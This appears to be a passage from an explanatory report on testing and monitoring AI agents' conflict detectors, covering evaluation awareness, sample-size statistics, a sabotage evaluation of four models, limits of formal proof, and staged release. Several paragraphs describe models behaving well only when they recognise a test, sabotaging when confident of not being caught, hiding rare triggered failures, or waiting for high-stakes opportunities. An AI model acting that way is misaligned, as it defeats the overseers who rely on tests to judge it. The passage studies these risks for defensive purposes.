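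Suppose a model hands every conflict to a human when it recognises a test, and otherwise misses 17% of conflicts, as it would in use. If it recognises 36.3% of tests, its measured miss rate is 10.8%. It would have to recognise 99.4% of them to bring the measured rate down to 0.1%. Occasional recognition therefore makes a poor detector look better, but not excellent. Testers who knew what share of tests the model recognised could compensate by using more cases, about 4,700 instead of 2,995 here, but they would have to guess that share if models don't always reveal that they suspect a test.

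An accuracy of 62% is still too high for a strict guarantee. Even if no observer could do better on those records, under the formula the frequency of a behaviour could differ by up to 24 percentage points between tests and use. Limiting the difference to 0.1 points would require the best possible accuracy to be at most 50.05%, and testers would need nearly four million comparisons to measure accuracy that precisely. The 62% is also only what one model achieved when asked, so a newer model might find cues that it missed.

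Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models. An automated judge flagged a few cases, but every one that people checked was a false alarm. The team calls this initial evidence, because a model might sabotage research only when very confident it wouldn't be caught, or when it met a trigger missing from the tests. The four models date from 2025, and the team expects more capable ones to recognise its scenarios as tests more easily.

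Evaluation awareness is a greater threat when the acting model is its own detector. A separate classifier that sees only one proposed command at a time has fewer cues that it is being tested, and the agent's incentive to pass a test doesn't affect the classifier's verdict. That verdict can still depend on accidental features of the test cases, such as an invented file name that never occurs in real work.

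Tests can expose frequent faults that a model fails to hide, even when the model recognises that it is being tested. If an agent goes beyond what people authorised in 1% of cases, both in tests and in use, 299 tests have a 95% chance of revealing this at least once. But a clean result doesn't rule out rarer or better hidden faults.

### Could a proof replace testing?

Developers can sample an agent's behaviour, but *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proves that no single procedure can analyse every agent's program and determine whether the agent will ever break a rule. Suppose such a procedure existed. For any computer program, a developer could build an agent that runs it and breaks the rule if and only if the program finishes. The procedure could then determine whether any program will ever finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program,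 so the supposed procedure cannot exist.

Turing's theorem rules out a checker that works for every agent, but it doesn't rule out a proof about a particular one. For example, an engineer can establish by inspection that a program without access to a delete command will never use one. Developers can also build systems that are easier to analyse, which is the purpose of simple guards. With a large language model, the practical obstacle is its size and opacity, which is independent of Turing's theorem. Nobody knows how to reason about the model's billions of learned numbers well enough to prove that it will recognise a conflict.

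The theorem also depends on the agent running without a time limit. If the agent runs for a fixed number of steps and has finitely many possible inputs and random choices, a checker could in principle try every possibility. Nayebi also claims that a checker can quickly decide whether an agent has any chance of breaking the rules within a fixed number of steps. His method runs the agent many times, adds random noise to protect privacy, and declares the agent safe if the average rate of violations is below one quarter.

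That method can't support the claim as he states it. An agent that breaks the rules in 10% of runs would normally pass, although the definition of safety requires the chance of breaking them to be exactly zero. A lower threshold and more runs would help with common failures. But an agent could draw a random 40-digit number in each run and misbehave only if it matched a number stored in its program, and no practical number of runs would be likely to reveal this. Limiting the number of steps makes the question answerable in principle, but it doesn't make rare failures easier to find. The checker needs the same 2,995 runs as before to rule out a failure rate of 0.1% with 95% confidence.

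### Releasing in stages

If tests before release can't show that the miss rate is low enough, developers can collect more evidence by releasing the system to a few users first. Bloomfield and Rushby describe this approach for conventional systems and call it "bootstrapping". An aircraft system may need to run for a billion hours over a fleet's lifetime, but in the first year only a few copies are flying, for perhaps 100,000 hours in total. If studying the design has already given developers strong confidence in the system, 10,000 hours of testing are enough to justify that first year. A first year without failures then helps to justify flying more copies in the second.

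Developers of AI detectors lack that prior confidence, so each stage is riskier. Suppose that before any testing, every possible miss rate seemed equally likely. After n conflicts without a miss, the chance of catching the next k as well is

(n + 1)/(n + k + 1)

A detector that has caught all 299 conflicts in a test therefore has only about a 50% chance of catching all of the next 299. If the first stage of release contains 30 conflicts, the chance of at least one miss is about 9%. By the time the total reaches 2,995, that chance has risen to 90%, however many stages there are. Small stages limit how many misses follow the first one before somebody can react, but they don't prevent the first.

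That trade-off is good if people can repair the damage, but less so for the first users. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that early users face a higher estimated risk than later ones, but argue that the risk is tolerable from the start. They also cite Koopman, who criticises bootstrapping that relies only on tests and accumulated experience. His criticism would apply to a developer who had no better evidence about a detector.

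Large AI companies can gather test cases faster than aircraft makers can. If an agent takes a million actions a day and one in 1,000 is a conflict, it meets 2,995 conflicts in about three days. These conflicts are real, so they match actual use and there is no simulation for the agent to recognise. But they count as evidence only if people find the conflicts that the detector missed. Complaints from users aren't enough, because they leave out damage that nobody has noticed. The company would also need to inspect a sample of the actions that the detector let through, checking some kinds more heavily than others to keep the work manageable.

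Aviation has institutions for learning from such evidence. Airlines report incidents, investigators look for causes, and regulators can order repairs or ground a fleet, as they did with the Boeing 737 MAX. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and fixing faults makes a fleet considerably safer in the long run, even if aircraft keep flying in the meantime and some repairs are imperfect. The same should apply to detectors, as long as fixing one kind of miss doesn't create others.

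Frequent updates weaken the case for relying on experience. Bootstrapping assumes that the future will resemble the past, and Bloomfield and Rushby list software updates among the changes that can break this assumption. A company that replaces its agent every few months can't simply add the new agent's record to the old one's. It could first run the new agent on a small share of the work and compare it with the old one, which would quickly reveal a large increase in misses but not a small one.

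A model that was waiting for an unusually valuable opportunity could also behave well throughout a small release. Low-stakes use would then provide little evidence about how the model would behave when the stakes were high, even after years. Developers can limit the danger by expanding an agent's permissions separately from its number of users, so that an agent with a good record on local files doesn't automatically get access to a production database.

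When harm is irreversible, it isn't acceptable to wait for a failure and learn from it. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using the same monitoring to look for near misses. If the detector lets a deletion through and a backup saves the data, the detector has failed even though nobody was harmed. A company that counted such events could learn about the detector's miss rate before a conflict got past every safeguard.
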